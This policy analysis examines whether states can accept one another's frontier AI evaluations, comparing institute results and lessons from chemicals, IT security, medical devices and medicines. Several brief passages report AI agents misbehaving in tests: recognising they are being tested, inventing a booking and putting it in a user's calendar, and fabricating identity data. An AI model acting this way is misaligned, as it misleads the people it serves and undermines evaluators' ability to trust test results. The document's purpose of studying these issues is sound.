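Problems with the tests caused some of the failures. The instructions for one Intercode puzzle gave the wrong file name, which made 4 of 10 attempts fail. In another puzzle, the agent couldn't download a file that anyone could open in a web browser. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's, though a more capable model could probably have worked around many of them.

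Taking part in these exercises doesn't show that an institute can reproduce the results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) looked at what each member did in all three exercises and found that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks and tools for the third exercise and graded the answers in Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. If states accepted results from every member of the Network, they would be relying on some institutes whose ability to run a test nobody has publicly checked.

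### The American and British tests of 2024

The American and British institutes tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published the results in November 2024. The next month they reported on OpenAI's o1, covering the same subjects except safeguards. The institutes published joint reports with scores and described the findings as preliminary because their time was limited.

The subjects overlapped almost completely, but the tasks did not. For hacking, the American institute used the 40 public Cybench puzzles. The British institute had 47 of its own choosing, some public and some private, and sorted them by difficulty. Each also tested other models for comparison:

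| Model | US puzzles: model, then best comparison model | UK apprentice-level puzzles: model, then best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 32.5%, 35% | 36%, 29% |
| o1 | 45%, 35% | 36%, 46% |

The two institutes disagreed about both models. Claude scored slightly below the best comparison model on the American puzzles and above it on the British ones, while the reverse was true of o1. Some of these gaps are small enough to be chance, and only two models were compared. Still, a third government that accepted only one of the reports would have got a different impression of o1 depending on which one it chose.

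The reports are more useful together than as substitutes for each other. If both institutes had used Cybench, they would have learned how well they could reproduce each other's scores, but they would have had no warning that o1's lead depended on the puzzles. This makes overlap harder to identify for a developer that wants fewer repeated tests, because two cyber evaluations with similar titles may measure quite different things.

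In 2025 the two institutes worked with OpenAI and Anthropic again, mainly to look for weaknesses in security and safeguards. That kind of work produces a list of problems for the developer to fix, so there are no separate scores to compare.

### The same tasks in Singapore and Korea

The most informative exercise for reciprocal acceptance involved only two institutes, one from Singapore and one from Korea. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports that each contributed six office tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's first day or booking a flight, and that both ran all twelve tasks ten times on each of the same three models. No attacker was involved. For example, an agent might have to arrange a meeting with another company without forwarding a private note about suing it.

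The institutes used the same scoring criteria and the same LLM judge, but built their software separately. Singapore mostly gave the agents simulated tools, while Korea connected some of them to live services. A fourth model played the user. It chatted with the agent directly in Singapore's tests, but in Korea's the agent had to call a tool to ask it a question.

The table shows the share of runs that met every criterion for doing the job correctly, every criterion for handling data safely, or both. Singapore's result comes first in each cell and Korea's second.

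| Tasks written by | Model | Fully correct | Fully safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 38%, 42% | 52%, 57% | 17%, 15% |
| Singapore | B | 58%, 35% | 100%, 98% | 58%, 35% |
| Singapore | C | 50%, 43% | 55%, 47% | 23%, 27% |
| Korea | A | 71%, 70% | 46%, 40% | 21%, 20% |
| Korea | B | 75%, 67% | 60%, 53% | 36%, 32% |
| Korea | C | 65%, 50% | 37%, 38% | 19%, 18% |

Baek and colleagues conclude that results are hard to reproduce with independently built software. This holds for the second row, where the two institutes differ by 23 points on whether Model B did everything right. A gap that large would arise by chance in only about 1 in 100 comparisons, and the two results would fail the kind of comparison test that accreditation bodies use. But in each of the other five rows, the institutes differ by less than 5 points in the last column, which is well within chance for about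 60 runs.

The institutes also agreed more closely on safety than on competence. Their figures for fully safe runs never differ by more than 8 points. In the second row, both found that Model B almost never mishandled data, and the whole gap between their results came from how often it finished the job correctly. A Korean regulator who wanted to know whether Model B leaked information in these tasks could have relied on the Singaporean result.

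Part of the remaining difference comes from how Singapore treated runs that hit its step limit. It left out 17 such runs of the Korean tasks, while none of Korea's runs hit its own limit. If Singapore had counted those runs as failures, the number of fully successful runs on the Korean tasks would have been almost identical: 12 in each country for Model A, 20 and 19 for Model B, and 10 and 11 for Model C.

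Two institutes can get similar averages for a model even when their results on single tasks differ widely. In Korea, Model C met all the criteria in 80% of its runs of the first Singaporean task, which involved sorting a departing employee's files for a successor. In Singapore, the share can't have been above 40%. Yet the model's totals over all six Singaporean tasks were close at the two institutes. A government that cared about one particular use, such as handling staff records, couldn't safely rely on the other institute's result for that use.

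The study doesn't show which part of the software caused the gaps, because the institutes deliberately used different set-ups instead of changing one thing at a time. The simulated user may have contributed. It sometimes invented facts, and in one run it gave a false booking number that the agent then relied on. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, it stopped acting as the user and started offering to help the agent.

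The scoring worked much better than in the Network's 2025 exercise. People checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with the LLM judge on 99% of the criteria in Singapore's runs and 96% in Korea's. The judge had an easier task this time because it answered several narrow questions about each run, such as whether any email contained an API key, a kind of password for software. The remaining disagreements were mostly about interpretation. When an agent read only the titles of some reports and never opened the ones containing secrets, the judge rated the run safe, but the human grader said it hadn't tested safety at all.

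### Why the same model gets different scores

Institutes that use the same tasks still have to decide how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities, and more effort doesn't always help. In the hacking tests of 2025, telling the better model to reason step by step lowered its Intercode score from 67.5% to about 62%, although Seah and colleagues found no significant effect of prompts across all the tests. Both models had nearly stopped improving before they had used a million tokens, and doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million barely raised the better model's Cybench score.

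Newer models make better use of a large budget, as Claude Mythos Preview did on The Last Ones. If institutes kept a fixed budget that was more than enough for one generation of models, they would badly underestimate the next. They would do better to agree on a rule, such as raising the budget until the score stops rising.

The time available for testing also matters. In 2024 the AI Security Institute described three levels of testing, ranging from automated tests, which take one or two weeks including the report, to work by human experts, which can take several weeks. It did not know how well a quick test predicts the result of a thorough one. A state that accepts an evaluation therefore needs to know which level of testing was used.

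How an institute counts repeated attempts can change a score more than almost anything else. A model that solves a task 20% of the time has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts, so one institute could correctly report 20% and another 89%. The higher figure matters to an attacker who can try repeatedly without anyone noticing, while the lower one matters to a company that wants dependable software. In the 2025 exercise, one model had mixed results on 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles, solving each in some attempts and failing it in others.

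Agents can often make up for a missing tool, but they may use many more tokens. When the institutes took away the tool for running Python programs, both models found other ways to run them, and their success rates fell only slightly. But on Intercode, one model used 13 times as many tokens as before and the other used 120 times as many. An institute with a small token budget could have recorded those runs as failures.

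A setting called temperature controls how random a model's answers are. One of the hacking agents scored about 39% lower on Intercode at the highest temperature tested than at the lowest, while the other's score hardly changed. Korea also varied the temperature in the fraud and leakage tests, with five runs at each setting, and found no significant difference. Differences in temperature may therefore distort comparisons in some tests but not others.

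Safeguards lower scores because a model that refuses to attempt a hacking task fails it. An institute with access to a version without safeguards will usually report greater capability than one that tests the public version. None of the joint exercises tested the same model both with and without its safeguards, so they don't show how large the difference is. It must vary greatly between models, because some refuse much more often than others.

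Two institutes that test a model with the same name may not be testing the same thing. Companies that run open-weight models for customers sometimes compress the weights to save money, or limit how much text the model can read at once. *Best Practice* (2026), the July guidance from the Network under its new initials, NAAIMES, warns that this can materially change what a model can do. Results can also differ between sizes of the same model. When Korea compared larger and smaller versions of the same models in 2025, the larger ones generally behaved more safely, but one did worse than its smaller version on fraud.

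Finally, a model may notice that it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues showed in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one transcript of a test and one of real use, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. In the Network's agent exercise, the two models mentioned being in a simulation in at least seven English runs. One made up personal data for a false identity application and then advised using such simulations responsibly.

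Institutes can get different results if one builds a more convincing test than another. In the flight-booking task that Singapore and Korea shared, an agent had its card refused, decided it was on a demonstration website and looked for a test payment button. Another agent couldn't open the booking page, invented a reservation and put it in the user's calendar. Agents rarely remarked that they might be in a test, and did so in only one of the twelve tasks. But a model can recognise a test without saying so, and evaluators don't yet have a reliable way to measure how often this happens.

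### What the Network has settled

The February 2026 consensus covers some of these problems in general terms. Besides the principles on objectives, repeatability and uncertainty, members agreed that evaluators should check their results for serious faults (for example, by reading transcripts), report each evaluation separately, and consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures. NIST (2026) called the consensus "preliminary" and said that the American centre would continue to advocate for US interests in the Network.

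The July guidance is much more practical. Evaluators who follow it record the exact model version, the company running the model, the test code version, and all prompts and settings. They also keep full logs of what the model and any LLM judge did. The logs are probably the most useful part for reciprocal acceptance, because another institute could regrade them without access to the model. Korea could apply its own criteria to a Singaporean run with little effort and find out whether a disagreement came from the scoring or from the run itself.

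The guidance also tries to stop evaluators from tuning a test until it gives a flattering result. It says they should set aside 20 to 30% of the questions, adjust their prompts and settings on the others, and report only the score on the questions they set aside. This makes results less biased but sometimes less precise. On a 100-question test, an evaluator might report a score based on just 25 questions, and a score near 50% would then have a margin of error of 20 points either way. NAAIMES notes that the number of questions matters more than the percentages, so larger tests avoid most of the problem.

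The guidance tells evaluators to check for a faulty copy of a model by comparing a few early results with published scores and investigating substantial differences. It doesn't say how large a difference is substantial. An acceptance agreement would need that number more than any other, because without it two institutes can both follow the guidance, get quite different scores, and have no agreed way to decide whether either made a mistake.

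Members also left open whether a cheaper version of a test is good enough and what evaluators should prioritize when they can't do everything. In February they had not agreed on whether every evaluation needs a risk model, or on how to test a complete AI system instead of only the model inside it. Several members have since published their own answers. France's institute advises starting with light tests and asking which results would change a decision, according to the AI Security Institute. Canada's institute argues for publishing as much as possible but withholding details that would help with an attack or spoil the test. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* presents that paper as part of a series by members, so the paper doesn't commit the other members.

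### What states could accept now

Scores on fixed sets of questions are the easiest results to accept, if software can check the answers and there are several hundred questions. The evaluator would have to report the exact model version and how it ran the model. Institutes already have shared guidance for these tests and can rerun a sample with little effort. But the scores are seldom enough to establish whether a model is dangerous. The AI Security Institute warned in 2024 against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

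States can also accept a well-documented success. If British logs show that a model broke into a simulated network, a failed attempt in Japan doesn't disprove that result, because the Japanese testers may have used a smaller budget or a worse prompt. Japanese experts would still want to read the logs, in case the model cheated or a faulty router gave it an unfair advantage, but they wouldn't need to run the model themselves.

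A finding that a model failed at a dangerous task is much harder to accept than a finding that it succeeded. When an institute reports that a model couldn't complete an attack, another government has to believe that nobody with more time, better tools or a different prompt could have made it succeed. A finding that safeguards hold is hard to accept for the same reason, especially for languages the institute didn't test. These are also the results that developers would most like other countries to accept, because they support releasing a model. A state could reasonably accept alarming results on fairly little evidence and ask for more before it relies on reassuring ones.

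Success rates for agents fall somewhere in between. Singapore's and Korea's results on data safety agreed well enough to suggest that detailed yes-or-no criteria can make even agent tests comparable, but that is one study of three models on office tasks. It would be unwise to assume the same for hacking or biology without a similar comparison. When an LLM judge scores answers in a language such as Telugu or Kiswahili, people who speak the language need to check the scores.

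Countries should be especially careful about writing fixed thresholds into an agreement. Suppose two countries had decided that an office agent may go on sale if it does everything right in at least half of its runs. On the Singaporean tasks, Model B would have passed in Singapore with 58% and failed in Korea with 35%. The countries could require a second institute to repeat any test whose result falls within, say, 15 points of a threshold, and let both institutes see the logs when they disagree.

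## Whether reciprocal acceptance lowers the standard of testing

An agreement to accept foreign evaluations could make testing worse even if every institute were honest. Members might agree only on tests that all of them can run. Developers might take each model to the most lenient institute. A model that three governments would otherwise have tested separately might be tested only once, with no second institute to catch what the first missed. States have accepted each other's tests of chemicals, IT products, medical devices and medicines for years, and their experience gives some idea of how serious these problems are.

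### Easy tests and lenient testers

The Network's members have agreed on detailed guidance only for automated tests, and some have no public record of running a model in a joint exercise. If a treaty covered only tests that all ten members could run, it would probably leave out cyber ranges like Zero Energy and most work on biological weapons. This would do little harm as long as the stronger institutes kept running their harder tests, but a finance ministry could later question whether its institute still needed engineers for tests that no treaty partner required.

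Letting developers choose their tester could lower the standard of testing more quickly. Suppose three institutes find a certain kind of flaw with probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If an authority assigned models to them at random, the chance of finding the flaw would be 0.6. A developer that only wanted a clean report and knew these probabilities would choose the institute with a 0.4 chance of finding it.

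Not every developer would choose the most lenient institute. Some want to find flaws before attackers do, and customers might give less weight to a report from an institute with a poor reputation. The temptation to choose a lenient one is greatest where a report has legal force, for example if it lets a company sell its model in twenty countries.

### What a second opinion is worth

If one tester finds a given flaw with probability 0.6, three testers working independently would all miss it with probability 0.4³, or 0.064, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 0.94. In a model with ten such flaws, one tester would miss four on average, and three testers together would miss fewer than one.

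This calculation assumes that testers' misses are independent, but testers who share a protocol are more likely to miss the same things. If Japan had borrowed the Zero Energy range from the UK, it would have borrowed the misconfigured router too, and both countries' scores would have had the same fault. Similarly, everyone who uses a protocol written only in English will miss a weakness in Zulu.

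Suppose that a shared protocol can't reveal a share *b* of the flaws, however carefully anybody runs it. A tester who finds 60% of all flaws must then be finding 0.6/(1 − *b*) of those the protocol can reveal. The chance that at least one of *n* testers finds a given flaw is

(1 − *b*) × [1 − (1 − 0.6/(1 − *b*))ⁿ]

| Share of flaws the protocol can't reveal | One tester | Two testers | Three testers |
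|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| 10% | 60% | 80% | 87% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% | 79% |
| 30% | 60% | 69% | 70% |
| 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

When a shared protocol can't reveal a fifth of the flaws, three testers using it find 79% of all flaws, while two testers working independently would find 84%. A government that wants a second opinion may learn more from one different test than from two more runs of the same one. Common protocols make it easier for states to accept each other's results, but they also make a second test less useful.

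The 0.6 chance that a tester finds a flaw is an assumption, and nobody knows the true figure. Extra tests also produce extra false alarms. If each of three independent testers wrongly reports a flaw in 5% of cases, at least one will do so in about 14%. Few models get three government tests today. If only the American and British institutes tested a model and they stopped repeating each other's work, the chance of finding a flaw would fall from 84% to 60% at worst.

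Repeating a test also uses staff who could be looking for something else. Suppose two institutes each have time for one test, and a model has as many biological flaws as cyber flaws. If both look for cyber flaws, they find 84% of those and none of the biological ones, or 42% of the total. If the first looks for cyber flaws, the second looks for biological flaws, and each accepts the other's results, they find 60% of both kinds. Acceptance would then improve testing, provided the second institute actually tested for biological flaws.

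### Chemicals: accepting the data

A company that wants to sell a new pesticide has to give each government data on its toxicity. The *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (May 1981) legally requires members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to accept such data from one another. The laboratory must have used the OECD's test methods and followed its principles of good laboratory practice, which govern how laboratories plan, perform, record and archive their studies. Each country still decides which data it requires and how to interpret them.

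At first the duty covered data from every member. A 1989 decision limited it to countries that inspect their laboratories and audit individual studies, according to the Government of Canada. In the UK, the medicines regulator, the MHRA, does this. According to its *Good laboratory practice (GLP) for safety tests on chemicals* (2025), laboratories can expect an inspection every 12 to 30 months, usually with at least ten working days' notice but sometimes with little or none. Inspectors audit finished and ongoing studies. The OECD evaluates each country's monitoring programme on site every ten years.

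The OECD's *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes* lists Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania and Luxembourg as countries that haven't passed this evaluation. They must accept data from countries that have passed, but no country has to accept theirs. Argentina joined without being an OECD member, and its full membership covers only industrial chemicals, pesticides and biocides.

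The OECD puts the savings at more than €309 million a year. The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* explains that this covers its whole programme on chemicals, using data from 2016 to 2018, and that it has already deducted about €8 million in running costs. About two-thirds comes from pesticides. Companies introduced 11 new ones a year, each needed about €21.5 million of tests, and the average product went on sale in 3.5 regions of the world. The OECD assumed that without the agreement, each additional region would reject 35% of the data and require new tests:

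11 × €21.5 million × 2.5 × 0.35 ≈ €207 million

The 35% figure comes from surveys of companies, which benefit from the system, although the OECD considers it conservative. It also implies that countries would accept about two-thirds of foreign data without a duty to. The comparable share for frontier models is unknown, and a test like Zero Energy costs far less to rerun than a pesticide study.

Laboratory standards probably rose, because a country has to inspect its laboratories before other countries must accept their work. The savings estimate doesn't show whether regulators now miss dangerous chemicals more often because they often rely on the same study. Regulators can still interpret that study independently and reach different conclusions, but they have no second experiment to compare it with.

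Chemicals are much easier to test repeatedly than frontier models, which can learn to pass a published test. The OECD can publish its more than 160 test methods for chemicals without that risk, and a toxicity study can stay useful for many years. Even so, the OECD has amended the methods almost every year, and in 2018 its Council let a technical committee make the changes itself. AI institutes would need at least that much freedom to update a shared test. A ten-year cycle for reviewing the institutes themselves would be far too slow, since an institute that was good at testing chatbots in 2023 might have been poor at testing agents three years later.

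### IT security: why members agreed to accept less

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. A laboratory, usually private and paid by the manufacturer, tests the product. A national body certifies the result, and other members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) accept the certificate. Certificates traditionally stated an evaluation assurance level from EAL1 to EAL7, the most thorough. Under the arrangement of May 2000, members accepted certificates up to EAL4.

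Federal News Network's *NSA revamps processes to more quickly approve commercial technology* reports that American officials concluded two laboratories could evaluate the same product and reach vastly different results, depending on what they chose to measure. The US stopped assigning the levels and began using protection profiles, which set security requirements for a particular type of product.

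Members of the CCRA took up a similar idea in Paris in September 2012, according to the CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012). They wanted to raise the general security of ordinary IT products without severely affecting their price or delaying them. Governments, manufacturers and laboratories would write collaborative protection profiles, so that different laboratories could get the same results. Recognition would depend on the common level that members could achieve for each type of product. Where no such profile applied, members would have to accept certificates only up to EAL2. The *Vision Statement* records that all members supported the new profiles, but two opposed this limit.

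The new arrangement took effect on 8 September 2014. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's IT security agency, BSI, confirms that recognition is limited to EAL2, except for checks on how a manufacturer fixes flaws after a sale. Members continued to recognise older certificates.

Some testers thought the members were giving up too much. The security laboratory atsec (2012) pointed out that the standard describes EAL2 as a low to moderate level of assurance. A government that needed more assurance for a product without a profile could no longer share the cost of the deeper evaluation with other members. A product might also have no suitable profile simply because it was new. An atsec evaluator complained in *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) that an evaluation which becomes a checklist has no value, because the tester stops looking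 at the product. Atsec sells evaluations and so has an interest in how much freedom laboratories get, but the complaint is fair, because testers who all work through the same list will tend to miss the same things.

Whether standards fell depends on whether the product has a profile. Without one, the most thorough evaluation that other members have to accept dropped from EAL4 to EAL2, so manufacturers probably have less reason to pay for more. For products with a profile, the tests are more comparable, though not necessarily better at finding weaknesses. Members could still demand more at home, and some European states had an agreement among themselves to accept higher levels, especially for smart cards.

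Each national body supervises its own laboratories, and bodies from other member countries periodically assess how well it does so. These checks evidently didn't make the results of deeper evaluations comparable enough for all members to keep accepting them.

This is the closest of the four cases to frontier AI. Evaluators in both fields look for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, depend heavily on skill, and test products that may change with the next update. CCRA members found it easiest to keep accepting tests that required little judgement, much as AI institutes find it easiest to agree on fixed sets of questions. But governments publish protection profiles, while frontier evaluation tasks have to stay secret.

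### Medical devices: the PIP breast implants

In the EU, a company that makes implants needs a certificate from a notified body, usually a private organisation that a member state has authorised to check medical devices. The company chooses and pays the notified body, and the certificate allows it to sell the implant throughout the EU. There were about 80 notified bodies in 2013.

The German organisation TÜV Rheinland certified the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which fraudulently filled breast implants with silicone that was not medical grade. French inspectors discovered this at the factory in March 2010. By then, surgeons had given PIP implants to about 40,000 women in the UK, 30,000 in France and 18,500 in Spain, according to EU Monitor. The company had also exported many to Latin America.

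According to the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 without examining its business records or having the implants tested. There is no good evidence that PIP chose TÜV Rheinland because it expected lenient treatment, and a company willing to hide its materials might have deceived other certifiers too. The scandal is better evidence of the danger of losing second opinions. British and Spanish authorities relied on the same certificate as the French, so PIP needed to deceive only one certifier to sell in all three countries.

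Each member state authorised and supervised its own notified bodies, and after the scandal many people doubted that states had done this well. ECA Academy's *Medical Devices* reports that in February 2012 the European Commission asked governments to review every notified body's authorisation and make sure that each body could carry out unannounced inspections. Officials from different countries then began to assess notified bodies jointly. The Commission counts 25 of these voluntary assessments in 23 countries between January 2013 and November 2014. They found problems that led to further measures.

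Rules of September 2013 made joint assessment compulsory, but only after tens of thousands of women had received the implants. A state could no longer authorise a notified body until experts from the Commission and other countries had helped assess it, and the state had to monitor the body regularly afterwards, according to Medical Xpress' *EU improves safety of implants after PIP scandal* (2013). The Commission reports that these assessments made states interpret the requirements more consistently. The European Commission's *Restoring confidence in medical devices* (2014) says that control of notified bodies had become tighter but that some improvements needed a stronger legal basis, which the EU provided with new regulations in 2017. The Commission was judging its own reforms, but outside experts now took part in decisions that each state had previously made alone.

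Courts also struggled to decide how suspicious a certifier should be. In February 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test devices, but had to act if they saw evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. It did not decide whether TÜV Rheinland was liable (Mezher, 2017, *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*). French appeal courts then applied the ruling differently. The Versailles court found in January 2021 that the company had done nothing wrong, while the Paris court found that some evidence could have led the company to take additional measures from September 2006, and didn't fully exclude its liability. TÜV Rheinland disputes the Paris decision in *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* and maintains that it never knew of any sign that the implants failed to meet the requirements.

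An agreement on frontier models should state in advance which findings require an evaluator to investigate further, such as missing logs or a score much lower than an older model's. It should also guard against a developer submitting one model for testing and selling another, as the French breast implant maker PIP did when it showed inspectors one kind of silicone and used a different one in its implants. Checking a cryptographic hash of the weights after release would reveal a substitution, but it would not detect a model that had recognised the test and behaved differently afterwards.

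### Medicines: years of checking the inspectors

The EU and the US limit which of each other's inspections of medicine factories they must accept. Their agreement, USTR's *United States – European Union Amended Sectoral Annex*, defines acceptance as relying on the facts in an inspection report, and each side still decides what level of protection it wants. The duty to accept a report covers only factories in the territory of the authority that inspected them, so a manufacturer can't choose a more lenient foreign inspector for an existing factory.

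The US and the EU first signed an agreement to accept each other's drug factory inspections in 1998 but never fully implemented it. A 2012 US law revived the idea by allowing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to recognise foreign inspectorates that it considered capable. *FDA Statement on Ensuring Patient Safety, Manufacturing Quality through EU Partnership*, by FDA officials Abram and Abdoo, describes how FDA staff observed the EU's 78-indicator audits of its national inspectorates and watched each inspectorate examine a factory. By July 2019, after five years of this work, the FDA had recognised all 28 inspectorates.

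Recognition began in stages. According to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026), the EU confirmed in June 2017 that the FDA's inspections were equivalent to its own. Acceptance started that November with the inspectorates the FDA had already approved. Germany followed in June 2019 and Slovakia in July 2019. The FDA did not finish assessing the authorities for veterinary medicines until 29 May 2026.

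The FDA could also recognise part of an inspectorate's work. The FDA's *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* shows that in June 2023 its recognition of Malta for human medicines excluded sterile drugs, and its recognition of Slovakia covered only factories making a narrow class of active ingredients. AI institutes could do the same. For example, Korea might accept Singapore's tests of office agents immediately but wait for evidence before accepting its tests of biological knowledge.

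Before the agreement, European and American inspectors sometimes visited the same factory in the same year, even if it had a good record. In 2019 the FDA cut its routine EU inspections by 25% because it could rely on its partners' reports, according to ECA Academy's *MRA*. The FDA expected to send more inspectors to higher-risk factories. Since July 2019, EU importers have not had to repeat quality tests on human medicines made and tested in the US.

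Each side must keep auditing its own inspectorates and warn the other about defects, recalls and counterfeits. Either side can reject a particular report if, for example, the report is inconsistent or a defect later appears in the medicine, but it has to give reasons. It can also inspect a factory itself, although the agreement treats this as an exception.

The agreement probably raised some standards, because inspectorates that wanted recognition had a reason to improve. Inspections fell by 25%, which is evidence that the agreement saved work but not that medicines became safer.

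The mutual audits would suit AI institutes well. British staff could watch Japanese engineers test a model, read the logs and then ask the engineers to find a planted flaw. But the process for human medicines took 21 years from the first agreement to the last recognition, which would be too slow for AI. Even a much shorter process would have to include regular reassessment, because AI testers need new skills more often than factory inspectors do.

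The agreement mainly covers routine inspections of factories whose products are already on sale, while the frontier model tests that governments and developers most want to avoid repeating take place before release. ECA Academy's *Despite MRA* reports that a group of EU inspectors said in 2021 that it had put work on including inspections before approval on hold.

### How to keep a minimum from becoming a maximum

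Defenders of reciprocal acceptance argue that a common minimum raises standards in the weakest regimes and need not limit the strongest. The four cases partly support this argument. The chemicals agreement leaves each country free to require more data, and the medicines agreement lets each side keep its own level of protection. In IT security, closer partners could accept higher levels among themselves.

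The weakest regimes don't necessarily become better testers, though. Luxembourg has to accept chemical data from abroad even though it hasn't passed the OECD's evaluation, and a country with few laboratories may have little reason to try. Likewise, Kenya might protect itself better by reading good British evaluations, yet never learn to run its own.

A minimum also leaves strong regimes free to test more thoroughly only if they can get the extra evidence they want. A government can keep a pesticide off the market until the company provides another study, but UK AISI has no such power over AI models. If the UK agreed to accept an American test, a developer could refuse the British one as redundant, and the minimum would become a maximum even if the treaty allowed further tests. A developer that wants several states to accept a report should therefore have to give any of them access for additional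 tests within a fixed period before release. States whose institutes depend on developers' goodwill would probably need a law to enforce this.

States would also need a rule for choosing which institute tests each model. They could copy the medicines agreement and assign each model to the institute in the developer's home country, but the American institute would then test most frontier models, and its mistakes would affect every participating state. Or they could choose at random from the institutes that had passed an assessment for that type of test, as Anthropic suggests for private evaluators. This would spread the work and stop developers from choosing the most lenient tester, but developers would have to trust more institutes with unreleased models.

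Members can keep some second opinions without repeating every test. After the main evaluation, another institute could spend a week looking for problems using its own methods instead of the common protocol. If the first tester found 60% of flaws and the second independently found only 30%, the chance that at least one of them found a given flaw would be 72%. This second check would be most useful when the main evaluation's results were reassuring.

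Accepted results should also expire. A six-month limit might work, with earlier expiry if the developer changed the model or gave it important new tools. A technical committee could replace the common tasks whenever models had learned to pass them, without ministers having to renegotiate the treaty. Members could let a few assessors from other countries inspect the new tasks in confidence, so that acceptance didn't depend on one institute's word that its test was difficult.

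A government may be tempted to treat acceptance mainly as a way to spend less. The FDA intended to use the time it saved by accepting foreign inspections to inspect riskier factories. If an AI institute stops repeating cyber tests and loses the engineers who ran them, nobody will do the biological tests meant to replace them. Members could guard against this by committing to a minimum number of original evaluations each year and publishing how many they completed.

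## Whether states that host developers will reciprocate

Reciprocal acceptance is an exchange, and most governments have little to offer the United States, where most frontier developers are based. The US government can influence who tests these developers' models before release. The UK has experienced testers but no comparable developer of its own, as London-based Google DeepMind belongs to an American company. A dispute in autumn 2026 over British access to American models showed how much this imbalance can matter.

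### The dispute over British access

A US executive order in June 2026 gave American agencies priority for voluntary early access to AI models. A classified threshold determines which models qualify, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI. British access still looked secure that month, when a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

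On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners, and UK AISI was not among them. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee by letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access. Kelly reports that the institute had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The letter also said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it had not lost access to American models in general.

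Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until US agencies had reviewed them. It cited two anonymous sources, a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter. The White House and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

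Nobody has established that this request was the reason the UK didn't get Mythos 5.1. Mint wrote that Anthropic appeared to have followed it, and LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* stated that the request led the company to exclude the UK. But Mythos 5.1 came out more than three weeks before Politico's story, and neither outlet says when the White House made its request. At the release, Anthropic said only that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad, according to the Greek news site Enikos.

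The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) says that, again, neither the companies nor the president's representatives immediately commented. The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the UK had worked with Washington and the developers to "retain" its access. He named only one model that UK AISI was testing, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Google was not one of the two companies in Politico's story. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* says ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

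Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories, so the actual interruption may have been longer or shorter. Outsiders can't easily check, because the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models it tests, as Narayan told Parliament in January (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

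The best evidence that access resumed came with the Zero Energy results on 1 December. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had gone on general sale two weeks earlier, and that OpenAI said UK AISI had tested a pre-release version. The institute plans to try other companies' models on the range (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026)). None of these accounts mentions whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

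### Second in the queue

The White House reportedly wanted American agencies to test first, which would still allow the UK to test later. The senior official told Politico that this had been US policy "with every new frontier model". That could be consistent with the UK's earlier access to Mythos and Fable if American agencies had finished testing those models before the British began.

But testing second can leave too little time before release. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and releases it on 1 April. If US agencies used all 30 days that the voluntary American framework allows, UK AISI would have about one day left, and even its quick automated tests take one or two weeks. It is unclear from the October reports whether UK AISI is now allowed to test alongside the US agencies or still has to wait for them.

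Reciprocal acceptance might not have solved the problem with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had given the model to American testers, so in principle the UK could have accepted their results without needing the model itself. But the White House's stated reason for going first was to secure American systems, and that would also be a reason to withhold a detailed cyber report. A report that describes how a model broke into a common type of network could help an attacker almost as much as the model could. The UK might have received only a short summary that it could not check.

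### What each side could trade

Access to models is the most valuable thing on offer, and the American government doesn't fully control it. UK AISI gets models through voluntary agreements with developers, but the government can discourage developers from sharing them or make sharing illegal. According to AISI, the 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes included sharing access to models. If Politico's account is right, the White House still made its request two years later.

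In response to the June restrictions on Anthropic's models, researchers at the University of Surrey suggested that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. A guarantee for evaluators would be easier to grant than one for ordinary customers, because it would cover only vetted staff in a single building. The US would still want an exception for emergencies, and the UK would want advance notice and a time limit whenever the US used it.

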